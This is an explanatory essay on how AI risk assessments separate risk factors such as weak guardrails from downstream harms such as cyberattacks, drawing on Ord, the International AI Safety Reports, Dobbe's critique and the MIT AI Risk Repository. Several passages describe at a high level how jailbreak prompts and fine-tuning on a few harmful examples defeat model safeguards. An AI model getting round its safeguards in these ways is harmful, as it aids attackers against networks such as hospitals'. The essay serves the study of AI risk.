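# Risk factors and downstream risks in AI risk assessment: weak guardrails and cyberattacks

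## What a risk factor is, and how it raises the risk of harm

Developers, governments and outside researchers assess AI risk by judging what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Most of these assessments distinguish particular harms, such as a cyberattack, from the conditions that make those harms more likely or worse. Such a condition is called a risk factor, and the risk of the harm it contributes to is called a downstream risk. The standard example, from the glossary of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, is that weak guardrails could let malicious actors use an AI system for a cyberattack. A guardrail is a safeguard built into the system so that it refuses or blocks harmful requests. Other safeguards include monitoring users and limiting who gets access.

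Weak guardrails do no harm by themselves. A model that would explain to anyone how to break into a hospital's network does no damage until somebody asks, follows the advice and gets in. Assessors care about guardrails partly because the developer can change them, while it has little control over who wants to attack a hospital or how well the hospital maintains its servers. But those outside conditions determine how much harm a given weakness leads to, so judging the guardrails is a different task from judging the harm.

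### Risk, hazard and vulnerability

Assessors mostly use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a week without electricity and a one-in-ten chance of a slow website are both risks, and ranking them requires both quantities. Ordinary usage is looser, and so is much writing on AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes several senses, including the probability of an unwanted event and the cause of one. Its example of the causal sense is the claim that insufficient testing of generative models is a significant risk. By the definitions above, insufficient testing is a risk factor, because it does harm only when a fault that testing would have caught reaches users.

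*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes its definitions from an existing standard, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an objective and a risk source as anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. "Risk source" is broader than "risk factor". A model that can write working attack code is a risk source. Weak guardrails raise the risk from that model, but they would raise it very little if the model could barely write code.

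Safety engineers have older words for the components. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide that carries the vocabulary of industrial safety over to AI, define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is their susceptibility to its damaging effects. A threat is a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. The terms fit together in an equation:

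Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign in the risk equation means only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. For example, a company may face the risk of a data leak through an outside supplier. Working with more trustworthy suppliers reduces the hazard, keeping suppliers out of the rooms where it stores sensitive data reduces exposure, and encrypting the data so that a thief cannot read it reduces vulnerability. A longer version of the equation divides the product by the ability to cope with an accident and recover from it.

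In the guardrail case, the threat is a person who wants to break into a network and has an AI system to help. Exposure is the set of networks that this person can reach, and vulnerability is the unpatched software on them. Weak guardrails make the threat more capable but don't change exposure or vulnerability. Because the three terms interact, weak guardrails matter more when networks are badly maintained than when they are well maintained.

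The terms vary with the analyst's point of view. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from the world. A security analyst would call a weak guardrail a vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit it with a cleverly worded request, while a safety analyst would call it part of the hazard. Khlaaf also complains that writers on AI use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, and gives a sample entry that separates the first two. The hazard is a language model whose biased output disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. The risk is the rating given to that hazard, with severity "critical" and likelihood "occasional". "Occasional" means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten, a hundredfold range that shows how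 coarse such ratings can be.

### The label depends on the harm in question

The theft of a model can be a harm or a risk factor, depending on the assessment. Hendrycks and Mazeika list model theft among operational risks, which concern an organisation's ability to run an AI system safely. The theft harms the developer because a rival or a criminal group now has a model that cost a great deal to make. In an assessment of cyberattacks, the same theft is a risk factor because the thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor it, and can try to stop it from refusing harmful requests.

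The chain extends in both directions. Pressure from competitors may lead a developer to skimp on guardrails, weak guardrails may help an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, and the shutdown may delay treatment and kill patients. The attack is downstream of the weak guardrails and is also a risk factor for the deaths. An assessor therefore has to decide which harm is being assessed before sorting events into factors and outcomes. An assessor who includes later attacks in the harm from a theft, and also lists those attacks separately, counts the same damage twice.

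A chain of events is also a simplification. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against searching for a single root cause, because complex systems have feedback loops and multiple causes that a chain leaves out. They recommend asking how various factors contributed to a failure, such as safety culture, the safety team's resources and competitive pressure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps causal pathways to each harm to find measures that suit a particular pathway. One factor can be part of many pathways. Weak guardrails may contribute to fraud as well as network intrusion, and intrusion also has contributing factors unrelated to AI, such as reused passwords.

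### Causes and markers, likelihood and severity

For the purposes of prevention, a risk factor is a cause, meaning that changing it while everything else stays the same changes the risk. A marker is associated with the harm but doesn't cause it. For example, yellow-stained fingers are more common among people with lung cancer because smoking stains fingers and damages lungs, but cleaning the fingers doesn't lower the risk of cancer. Posts on criminal forums that praise a particular AI model are probably closer to a marker of misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Investigators can use these posts to decide where to look, but deleting them would presumably stop few attacks.

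Correlation is easiest to mistake for causation when comparing one model with another. Suppose developers put their strongest guardrails on their most capable models, and criminals prefer capable models. Well-guarded models might then be used in more attacks than poorly guarded ones, even though their guardrails had prevented some attacks. A comparison can also exaggerate the harm from weak guardrails. A careless developer may have weak guardrails and also skip checks on new accounts, so damage caused by the missing checks could be attributed to the guardrails. A clean comparison would vary only the guardrails and keep the model, its users and the period fixed, which is hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

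Factors also differ in whether they raise the likelihood of harm, its severity, or both. Weak guardrails mainly raise the likelihood that an attack succeeds. A hospital without backup copies of its records may be no easier to break into than one with them, but a break-in will do more damage. A model that helps an attacker write self-spreading code could raise both the chance of getting in and the number of machines affected. These factors need different remedies. A model's refusals can help prevent a break-in, but the hospital still needs backups to limit the damage if one happens.

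### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Calling something a risk factor does not show how much it raises the risk. One way to measure this comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks, which threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By his definition, as restated in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), a risk factor is a situation, state of affairs or event that may not be an existential risk directly, but can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduce our ability to respond to one.

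Ord took the idea from public health. Researchers who study the global burden of disease divide ill health by its immediate causes, such as cancer and heart attacks, but they also ask how much of the total would disappear if nobody smoked. That research continues: IHME's *From air pollution to smoking* (2024), an interview published by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, describes an analysis of health risk factors in more than 200 countries. Ord asks the same kind of question about catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and f the level of the factor. The factor's contribution to the risk is then

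P(X | f at its present level) − P(X | f at its minimum)

or the chance of catastrophe as things stand, less the chance if the factor were as low as it could go.

Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, he guessed that eliminating any chance of such a war would remove about a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. He put the total risk at one in six, so great-power war contributes one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. He put the risk from asteroids far below one per cent. On these figures, a condition that is not itself an existential risk adds more to the total risk than an event that could end humanity directly. Ord stresses that the two figures can be compared directly because both are amounts of the same total risk.

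Under this measure, the contributions of different factors can add up to more than 100 per cent. If every successful intrusion of some type needs both a helpful AI model and an unpatched server, fixing either one prevents all the intrusions, so each factor contributes 100 per cent of the risk and the two together contribute 200 per cent. Ord makes the same point in the interview, saying that factors overlap, so once one has been removed, removing another reduces the risk by less than its own figure. The measure shows what would happen if one factor alone changed, not how to divide blame among the factors.

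The comparison also has to describe the effect of deliberately changing the factor, which the notation does not guarantee. Read as ordinary statistics, the two conditional probabilities compare worlds where the factor happens to be high with worlds where it happens to be low. A marker, which is associated with harm but does not cause it, could then count as a risk factor. Ord's explanation avoids this problem because he imagines pressing a button that makes great-power war impossible and then seeing how much risk is left.

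A risk factor can raise risk in some ways and lower it in others. poppinfresh (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, a pseudonymous forum post, traces several pathways from rivalry between great powers to catastrophe. Tension may block cooperation against other dangers and speed up the development of new weapons. But it may also lead countries to adopt more varied policies, so that they do not all make the same mistake, and encourage investment in defence. poppinfresh was too unsure of the net effect to include tension in the numerical model, which covers only actual war. Ord's book also allows for variables that raise risk over one part of their range and lower it over another. The strictness of guardrails might be such a variable. A model that refuses every question about software flaws also refuses the staff who want to repair them, so past some point,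 stricter refusals could reduce security overall.

*A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post by four readers, praises Ord's concept of risk factors and his mathematics but doubts the numbers that go into them. Existential catastrophes have no track record from which to derive a base rate, and forecasters get almost no feedback on whether their estimates are good. This objection applies fully to the guess of one tenth for great-power war. It applies less to cyberattacks, which happen constantly and which investigators can count, although they can't count the attacks that would have happened under different guardrails.

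The formula also has to change when it is applied to cyberattacks instead of existential catastrophes. Ord can use probabilities alone because, according to the critique, existential catastrophes are all roughly equally bad. Cyberattacks range from a defaced website to a regional blackout, so the natural change is to replace the probability of catastrophe with expected harm. A factor's contribution is then the expected harm at its present level minus the expected harm at its minimum. This also counts factors that make attacks more severe, such as the missing backups.

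Ord himself calls the idea of risk factors dangerous. Almost anything society values, such as education, affects existential risk in some way, and people may use the label to justify work they already wanted to do. The same temptation exists in AI risk assessment, where it is easy to list many risk factors but hard to estimate how much each one contributes.

### A worked example with invented numbers

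How much weak guardrails raise the risk of harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, and two terms describe the difference. Uplift is how much better a given threat actor (a person or group that tries to cause harm) or type of threat actor does with an AI system than with the other means available. Marginal risk is the total risk a model adds, across everyone who might use it, beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

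The following example is invented, and none of its numbers is an estimate. Suppose that N people attempt an attack in a given year. Safeguards stop a share s of them from getting help from an AI system. The people who do get help succeed with probability q₁. Those whom the safeguards stop turn to other means, such as ordinary hacking tools or a different model, and succeed with probability q₀. The expected number of successful attacks is

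N[(1 − s)q₁ + s·q₀]

Suppose there are 1,000 attackers (N), and that 3 per cent of those who get help succeed (q₁), compared with 1 per cent of those who don't (q₀). If safeguards keep 90 per cent of the attackers from getting help, 3 of the 100 who get help succeed and 9 of the 900 who use other means succeed, for a total of 12 successful attacks. If the safeguards weaken and stop only half, 15 of the 500 who get help succeed and 5 of the other 500 succeed, for a total of 20, which is 8 more than before.

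Now suppose somebody releases an alternative tool nearly as good as the AI system, so that q₀ rises to 2.5 per cent. Weakening the safeguards by the same amount then has a much smaller effect.

| Chance of success by other means (q₀) | Successes when safeguards stop 90% | Successes when safeguards stop 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 2.5% | 25.5 | 27.5 | 2 |

Rearranging the formula makes the reason plain:

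N·q₀ + N(1 − s)(q₁ − q₀)

The first term is the number of successful attacks without the model. The second is the number the model adds, which is its marginal risk counted in attacks, and the difference q₁ − q₀ is the uplift. Weakening the safeguards therefore adds N times the drop in s times the uplift, which is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 8 attacks in the first row and 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.005 = 2 in the second. With 10,000 attempts, the first row's increase would be 80. The increase would be zero if there were no uplift, even if the guardrails were removed entirely. If the model's advice were bad enough to make attackers do worse than they would alone, weaker guardrails would reduce the number of successful attacks.

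So a test that finds a model refuses fewer harmful requests than before is not enough to predict how much harm will follow. The effect grows with the number of attempts and with the uplift, which depends on the attackers' alternatives. Ord's measure can be calculated from the same numbers. When safeguards stop half the attackers and q₀ is 1 per cent, weak guardrails contribute 10 successful attacks, which is the difference between the present 20 and the 10 that would remain if safeguards stopped everyone. If no achievable safeguard could stop more than 95 per cent of attackers, at least 11 attacks would still succeed, and the contribution would be 9.

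The same change can look large or small depending on whether it is compared with the marginal risk or with total successes. In both rows of the table, the marginal risk grows fivefold, from 2 attacks to 10 in the first and from 0.5 to 2.5 in the second. Total successes rise by two thirds in the first row and by about 8 per cent in the second. For the second row, a critic of the developer could truthfully quote the fivefold growth and the developer the 8 per cent.

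The second row also has more successful attacks at either level of safeguards. A developer who sees it as a reason to worry less about guardrails should check where the alternative came from, because it may be another company's poorly guarded model. Suppose two equally capable models have no working guardrails, and q₀ stays at 1 per cent for attackers who can use neither. All 1,000 attackers get help from one or the other, and 30 succeed. If one developer tightens its guardrails, the attackers switch to the other model and the total stays at 30. Each developer can correctly say that tightening its own guardrails alone makes no difference. If both tighten so that 90 per cent of attackers get help from neither, the total falls to 12. Marginal risk is a sound basis for judging a single release, but it can miss a danger that several releases create together.

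### What the formula leaves out

Full models of cyberattacks break the two success probabilities into many steps, but even for a rough sketch, the formula leaves out things that could change its answer. It assumes that everyone the safeguards stop carries on by other means, when in reality some would give up. If half of them do, then with q₀ back at 1 per cent the expected successes are 7.5 under strong safeguards and 17.5 under weak ones, so weakening the safeguards adds 10 successful attacks rather than the 8 the simple formula gave. Weak safeguards may also increase N, because word that a model helps with anything can attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If another 500 attackers joined, the 20 successes that the simple formula gives under weak safeguards would become 30.

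The share s counts people, but tests of refusals often count requests, and a person whom the model refuses can reword the request and ask again. A refusal rate per request therefore overstates the share of determined people whom the guardrail stops. Suppose a guardrail blocks nine harmful requests in ten and each try is independent of the last. Someone who tries ten times then has only a 35 per cent chance of being refused every time. If all the attackers are this persistent, s is 0.35 rather than the 0.9 that the test suggests, and the expected successes are about 23, not 12. The real gap is probably smaller, because a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one.

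Detection can change the result in either direction. A developer that monitors its users may notice an attack in preparation and close the account or alert the victim, which lowers q₁ without any change in refusals. But a person whom the guardrails turn away may switch to a model that runs on a private computer, where nobody monitors its use. The formula counts that person as stopped, even though the attempt goes ahead.

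Finally, the formula counts attacks but doesn't measure the damage they do. Suppose an attack with the AI system's help does $2 million of damage on average and an attack without it does $1 million. Under strong safeguards, the 3 assisted and 9 unassisted successes cause $15 million of damage, and under weak safeguards, 15 and 5 cause $35 million. The number of successful attacks rises by two thirds, while the damage more than doubles. Averages can still mislead if damage is very uneven, because a single attack on a power grid could cost more than all of that year's other attacks combined.

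## The International AI Safety Report and its changing definition

The weak-guardrails example comes from a series of four official documents. The first is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, an October 2023 discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Countries at the summit then agreed to support an independent scientific report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024. Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues published the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) in January 2025, and a new edition followed in February 2026. The documents differ on what a risk factor increases and on which conditions count as one, and the latest edition no longer uses weak guardrails as its example.

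### Six risk factors in the UK paper

Before it turns to any single danger, the UK paper reviews "cross-cutting risk factors", meaning technical and social conditions that could make several risks worse. It lists six:

- Developers find it difficult to design safe models for open-ended uses such as conversation and writing code.
- Evaluating whether a model is safe remains an unsolved problem.
- It may be difficult to track how people deploy and use models.
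- The industry has not yet established safety standards.
- Developers may have too little incentive to invest in reducing risk.
- A few companies may come to hold much of the market power.

Individual risks come afterwards, under the headings of societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Cyberattacks are under misuse.

The UK government discusses weak guardrails under the difficulty of designing safe models, rather than in a separate entry. It explains there that AI systems often fail in situations unlike their training data. Safeguards against harmful requests, such as a request to design a cyberattack, are also unreliable. Users had defeated them with "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get round a safeguard, and often it was enough to tell the model to respond affirmatively. On this account, weak guardrails result from a general lack of robustness that remained unsolved despite thousands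 of published papers, so a developer who blocked one jailbreak could still expect others to work.

In its discussion of cyber risk, the paper says that users frequently used jailbreaks to get round the measures meant to stop criminals, but that the uplift was limited because the models often made things up or gave unhelpful answers. In the previous section's formula, safeguards stopped a small share of determined attackers, but the difference between q₁ and q₀ was also small. The government expected that difference to grow as models improved. The same weak guardrails would then lead to more harm.

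The six conditions differ in how close they are to the harm. Too little incentive to invest in safety may be one reason guardrails are weak, so the list includes both a possible cause and its effect. This is harmless in a list of concerns, but the two contributions overlap, so simply adding them would count the overlap twice.

### Where the example comes from

The UK paper's glossary defines risk factors as elements or conditions that can increase downstream risks. In its example, weak guardrails ("risk factor") could enable someone to misuse an AI system for a cyberattack ("downstream risk"). The government updated the online version in April 2025, so the entry could in principle date from after 2023.

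The UK wording is probably the original. The interim report's glossary repeats the definition word for word, but in its example weak guardrails could enable an actor "to malicious use an AI system". This error would make sense if an editor had taken an existing sentence with the verb "misuse" and replaced it with "malicious use", the term in the interim report's chapter headings.

Both glossaries use the same definition, but its meaning differs slightly because they define "risk" differently. The UK glossary defines AI risks as potential harmful outcomes, so a downstream risk is the cyberattack itself. The interim report defines a risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so the downstream risk is the likelihood and severity of a cyberattack. The later meaning fits better with the idea that a factor can "increase" a risk.

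The interim report's main text separately defines risk factors as "distinct from risks" and as increasing the likelihood or impact of risks occurring. Distinguishing risk factors from risks is useful, but the rest of the definition is muddled. Harms occur, not risks, and if a risk already includes a likelihood, referring to the likelihood of a risk counts the same thing twice.

The glossary of the 2025 report avoids this problem by defining risk factors more vaguely, as properties or conditions that can increase the risks of an AI system. The example still includes the guardrails and the cyberattack but no longer uses the term "downstream risk", which still appears in the report's discussion of evaluation. The new wording also makes the risk sound like a property of the system alone, although attackers and victims affect it too.

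The February 2026 edition has the clearest of the four definitions. It defines a risk factor as a property or condition that can increase the likelihood or severity of harm. This correctly applies likelihood and severity to the harm, and it covers conditions outside the AI system, such as a hospital's lack of backups.

### From risk factors to general challenges

The interim report expanded the UK list to eleven factors, seven technical and four societal, and moved it to the end of the chapter on risks. Weak guardrails came closer to having their own entry, because one of the technical factors was that developers could not prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in all circumstances. According to the report, some researchers want safety measures that rule out all overtly harmful behaviour in every situation, but developers were failing to meet the much lower standard of ruling out any single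 such behaviour in situations they could foresee, including jailbreak attempts.

The full report of January 2025 calls most of these factors "general challenges" for risk management and policymaking, and moves them from the chapter on risks to the chapter on managing risks.

| Risk factor in May 2024 | Place among the challenges of January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Systems have too many uses to test them all | Kept |
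| Developers barely understand how models work internally | Kept |
| Systems can act on unintended goals | Combined with overtly harmful behaviour |
| Developers cannot always prevent overtly harmful behaviour | Combined with unintended goals |
| A fault can quickly reach users around the world | Kept |
| Methods for assessing risk are immature | Kept, as an "evaluation gap" |
| Developers are building more autonomous systems | Kept, and moved to the top |
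| Competition weakens incentives to reduce risk | Kept |
| Regulation struggles to keep pace | Kept |
| Lack of transparency makes liability hard to determine | Kept |
| Tracking how people train, deploy and use models is difficult | Absorbed into the challenge on liability |
| No equivalent | Society may come to depend on a few powerful companies |

The old list of risk factors became the new list of challenges with few changes to the items, but the definition changed more. A risk factor makes a harm more likely or more severe, whereas a challenge makes risks harder to manage. "Challenge" is arguably the more accurate word for immature safety tests. They don't help anyone hack a hospital, and they raise the risk only if a developer releases a model it would have held back after better tests. But the word is too weak for autonomous systems, which could automate part of an attack and so directly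 make it more likely. The report itself describes these systems as increasing risk.

The new version explains more about why developers might neglect safety. It gives estimates of $40 million for training GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, and a few cents for answering a query. With high upfront costs and low costs per use, the leading developer can capture a large market quickly. If skipping some safety testing is enough to take the lead, developers have a strong reason to skip it. The report says that nobody has studied safety investment in the AI market directly, so the argument rests on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial aviation. It also notes that developers have a reason to invest in safety, because a harmful release can damage a company's reputation.

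The 2025 version drops the interim report's rule that each item on the list had to contribute to several risks by raising their likelihood or impact. Without that rule, a reader who wants a list of risk factors has to work out which challenges are factors and which are only obstacles to measuring or governing them. The 2025 version still uses the term "risk factor" in a passage on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It applies the term to the fact that nobody can withdraw such a model after finding a dangerous fault.

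Market concentration has changed category the most. The UK government counted it as a risk factor. The interim report listed it as a risk, because many sectors could fail together if they all relied on one faulty system. The 2025 report puts it in both categories, as a risk and also as a challenge, because a company that expects a government rescue may take more chances with safety. Both labels are defensible, since the choice depends on the harm in question, but an assessor who scores both entries may double count.

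### Misuse through a developer's service and misuse after theft

The February 2026 glossary gives poor cybersecurity as its example of a risk factor, since it could make it easier for malicious actors to obtain and misuse an AI system. The glossary has no entry for guardrails, but it defines a "safeguard" as any measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm. This change of vocabulary may partly explain why the old example was dropped, but "weak safeguards" would have fitted the old sentence just as well, and the new example describes a different way for harm to come about.

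In the guardrails example, the attacker needs only an account. The model runs on the developer's computers, the attacker asks it for help, and the guardrail fails to stop the answer. The developer can still see the requests, close the account and repair the guardrail.

In the new example, someone first has to steal the model, by breaking into the developer's network or with an employee's help. The developer can't take the copy back, and the thief can run it unmonitored and try to remove its refusals. Removing them can take little effort. The 2025 report cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

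The UK paper already covered both routes, under separate risk factors. It listed jailbreaks under the difficulty of designing safe models, and model theft under the difficulty of tracking how models are used. The government judged that developers would need to invest much more in security to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The paper also described an intermediate case, in which researchers used answers from GPT-3.5's ordinary service to train another model, Alpaca. They copied some of GPT-3.5's abilities without stealing the model, but Alpaca lacked its safety features.

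The invented example from the previous section shows how the two risk factors interact. There, 12 of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed when safeguards stop 90 per cent of attackers from getting the model's help, and 20 succeed when safeguards stop half. If a thief posts the model online and all 1,000 attackers use it without safeguards, 30 attacks succeed, at the example's success rate of 3 per cent for attackers with help. The theft adds 18 successful attacks under the stronger safeguards and 10 under the weaker ones.

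Theft of a model adds more attacks when its guardrails are strong, because there is more protection to lose. A developer that improves its model's refusals but neglects its network security therefore increases the harm that theft would add. Likewise, good network security does less to protect the public if the developer's own service will help anyone who asks.

The two routes also differ in how long their effects last. A 5 per cent chance of such a theft in a given year adds 0.9 expected attacks in that year under the stronger safeguards, while letting those safeguards weaken from 90 to 50 per cent adds 8. The guardrails therefore look far more important in that year, but the developer can repair them the next month. The stolen copy would keep adding attacks every year until something better replaced it or defenders caught up. A thief who kept the copy private would probably add fewer attacks,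 though a group capable of robbing a leading AI developer might do more damage with each one.

The new example illustrates the distinction less clearly than the old one, in which a reader could see at once which was the factor and which was the harm. The new example ends with misuse in general, without naming a particular harm such as a cyberattack. It also doesn't specify whose cybersecurity is poor. The sentence makes sense only if it means the developer's, or that of whoever else holds the model, but a hospital's poor cybersecurity is also a risk factor for cyberattacks.

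### The system-safety critique

About a week after the January 2025 report came out, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) objected to how the report frames safety. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has studied accidents in software-based systems for decades. The discipline's central claim is that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who operate it, the rules they follow and the organisation around them. An engineer therefore can't establish that a system is safe by examining one component.

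The 2025 glossary defines a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters. Dobbe points out that this definition excludes users and everything else that isn't technical. It therefore also excludes remedies such as training requirements, working protocols and outright bans. The report concludes that technical risk assessments often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe finds this unsurprising, since technical measures typically aren't intended to address contextual factors.

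Much of the argument depends on distinguishing reliability from safety. A reliable component does its job consistently, but reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still do grave harm when someone uses it to target a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

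The same reasoning applies to guardrails. A filter that blocks nearly every harmful request is a reliable component, but a neglected hospital may be in danger even if every model refuses to help. Dobbe makes a related criticism of developers who treat the model as given and then add filters and further training to control its output. In Dobbe's view, these additions may improve reliability but can't by themselves support a claim of safety.

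The reports address social conditions as well as technical ones. All three lists include competition between developers or their weak incentives to reduce risk, and the two later ones add slow regulation and unclear liability. The interim report covers only technical remedies but calls nontechnical ones equally important. Much like Dobbe, the 2025 report criticizes current evaluations for concentrating on the model and giving too little attention to its uses, its audience and other contextual factors. Dobbe welcomes the report's passage on system safety engineering but notes that the executive summary omits it. Dobbe also acknowledges that the report discusses competitive pressure and the information gap between companies and governments.

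A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that the societal factors in all three lists leave out the organisations that attackers target. They concern the companies that make AI and the governments that regulate it, not whether potential targets repair known software flaws, keep backups or train their staff. Staff training and the capacity to recover seem to qualify even if the lists are only for conditions that affect many risks, because they matter for fraud, accidents and sabotage as well as cyberattacks. Unrepaired software matters mainly for cyberattacks, so its omission is easier to defend.

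Dobbe also objects to separating technical from social matters, because engineers and social scientists then each study their own half and miss the interactions. The 2025 report lists them separately, but its account of competition connects them by explaining how market pressure could lead a company to test its models less thoroughly. The lists don't show how such connections could lead to a particular harm, for example from market pressure to a weak guardrail to an attack on a hospital.

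System safety is harder to apply when the harm is deliberate. In aviation, airlines and regulators can redesign procedures, retrain pilots and change equipment together because they have authority over most of the system. No one has similar authority over an AI developer, a criminal group and a hospital in another country. For many safety-critical settings, Dobbe recommends simpler, more specialised systems instead of general-purpose AI, but a criminal could still use a general-purpose model to attack a hospital that followed this advice.

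The February 2026 glossary is closer to Dobbe's position in some respects, though the critique may not have influenced it. It defines safety as a system being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, whereas the 2025 version defined it as avoiding harmful outputs. It also adds an entry for systems-theoretic process analysis, a method from the system-safety tradition that looks for accidents caused by interactions between components, people and their surroundings. However, it still defines an AI system as models and components such as a chat interface, without mentioning the people who use it.

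## The MIT AI Risk Repository, a list that holds causes and harms together

The UK paper and the interim international report discussed risk factors under a separate heading from harms. The AI Risk Repository, a free online database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), puts both in a single list, so a weak guardrail and a cyberattack can each count as a "risk". The list is useful for finding out what could go wrong, but it becomes harder to use once people attach numbers to its categories, as a panel of experts did in late 2025.

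### How the researchers built the list

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues collected existing classifications of AI risk in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). Their searches and requests to experts produced 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that picked which articles to show next based on their earlier choices, then read 91 in full and kept 43. By March 2025 they had added 22 more documents, for a total of 65 documents and 1,612 entries. The journal version, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues' *The AI risk repository* (2026), has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. One of the nine newest documents is the UK government's discussion paper, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

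The researchers excluded works that discussed only the sources of risk at a high level of abstraction. The repository still includes causes, because many of the remaining documents listed them as risks. The team also defined an AI risk broadly, as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with the development or deployment of AI. That definition covers both a failed safeguard and a hospital shutdown. Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly defined risk, and the team copied each entry as it appeared in the source. The database therefore preserves the documents' inconsistencies about what counts as an AI risk.

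When they came to sort the entries, Slattery and colleagues found that the existing classifications were of two kinds that did not fit together. Some described how, when or why a danger arises, while others named particular hazards and harms. The team therefore made two taxonomies and applied both to the same entries. The Causal Taxonomy records three things:

- Entity: whether a human, an AI system or something else causes the risk.
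- Intent: whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

The Domain Taxonomy divides risks into seven subject areas, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. In the 2025 count, authors attributed 39 per cent of the risks to humans and 41 per cent to AI systems, and they described nearly equal shares as intentional and unintentional. The most common combination, at 18 per cent, was intentional human action after an AI system's deployment, such as using a chatbot to write malicious software.

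The causal taxonomy can give a risk factor and a harm the same three labels, because it records who was behind an entry, not which condition made it more likely. By its definitions, a person who talks a model out of refusing and a person who uses the model's answer to break into a network are both humans acting intentionally after deployment. The names of the two taxonomies suggest that one contains risk factors and the other contains harms. In the summary of the 2026 article, Slattery and colleagues encourage this reading by describing the first as sorting risks by their origins and the second by their effects.

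### The guardrails example in the repository

The Domain Taxonomy does separate the two but gives them equal status. It spreads the parts of the guardrails example over five subdomains in four of its seven domains.

| Part of the example | Subdomain | Share of entries, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rush to release a model | Competitive dynamics | 1% |
| The model is able to help with hacking | AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 4% |
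| Its safeguards work unreliably | Lack of capability or robustness | 9% |
| An attacker words a request to get round them | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 7% |
| The attacker uses the model to write malicious software | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | 5% |

The MIT AI Risk Repository has no separate subdomain for weak guardrails. Slattery and colleagues discuss jailbreaks under security vulnerabilities, but the UK government had earlier treated them as a symptom of poor robustness, which is a different subdomain in the repository. Documents in the database also classify jailbreaks differently. According to the repository's summaries of frameworks added in December 2025, one survey counts jailbreaking as malicious use and another counts it as a security vulnerability.

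Some of the entries that Slattery and colleagues quote describe causes, while others describe the harms that can follow. One entry is "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", meaning a model's ability to withstand deliberate manipulation and to cope with situations unlike its training data. Poor resilience is a risk factor that makes misuse easier, and "Misuse" is another category in the list. Two other entries concern privacy. One covers the "trustworthiness and privacy issues" that come with external tools, such as online services that an AI application calls on. The other is "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". If an outside tool leaks a patient's medical record, both entries apply to the same leak, the first as its cause and the second as the harm.

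The coding rules place each entry in its single most relevant subdomain, even though the subdomains overlap. This keeps an entry from appearing under two headings, but it does not prevent the duplication that arises when a cause and its effect enter the database as separate entries.

### What 272 experts were asked

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the 24 subdomains as the questionnaire for a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, drawn from universities, companies, governments and civil society. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

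For each risk within their expertise, panel members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risk, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

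These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
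| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

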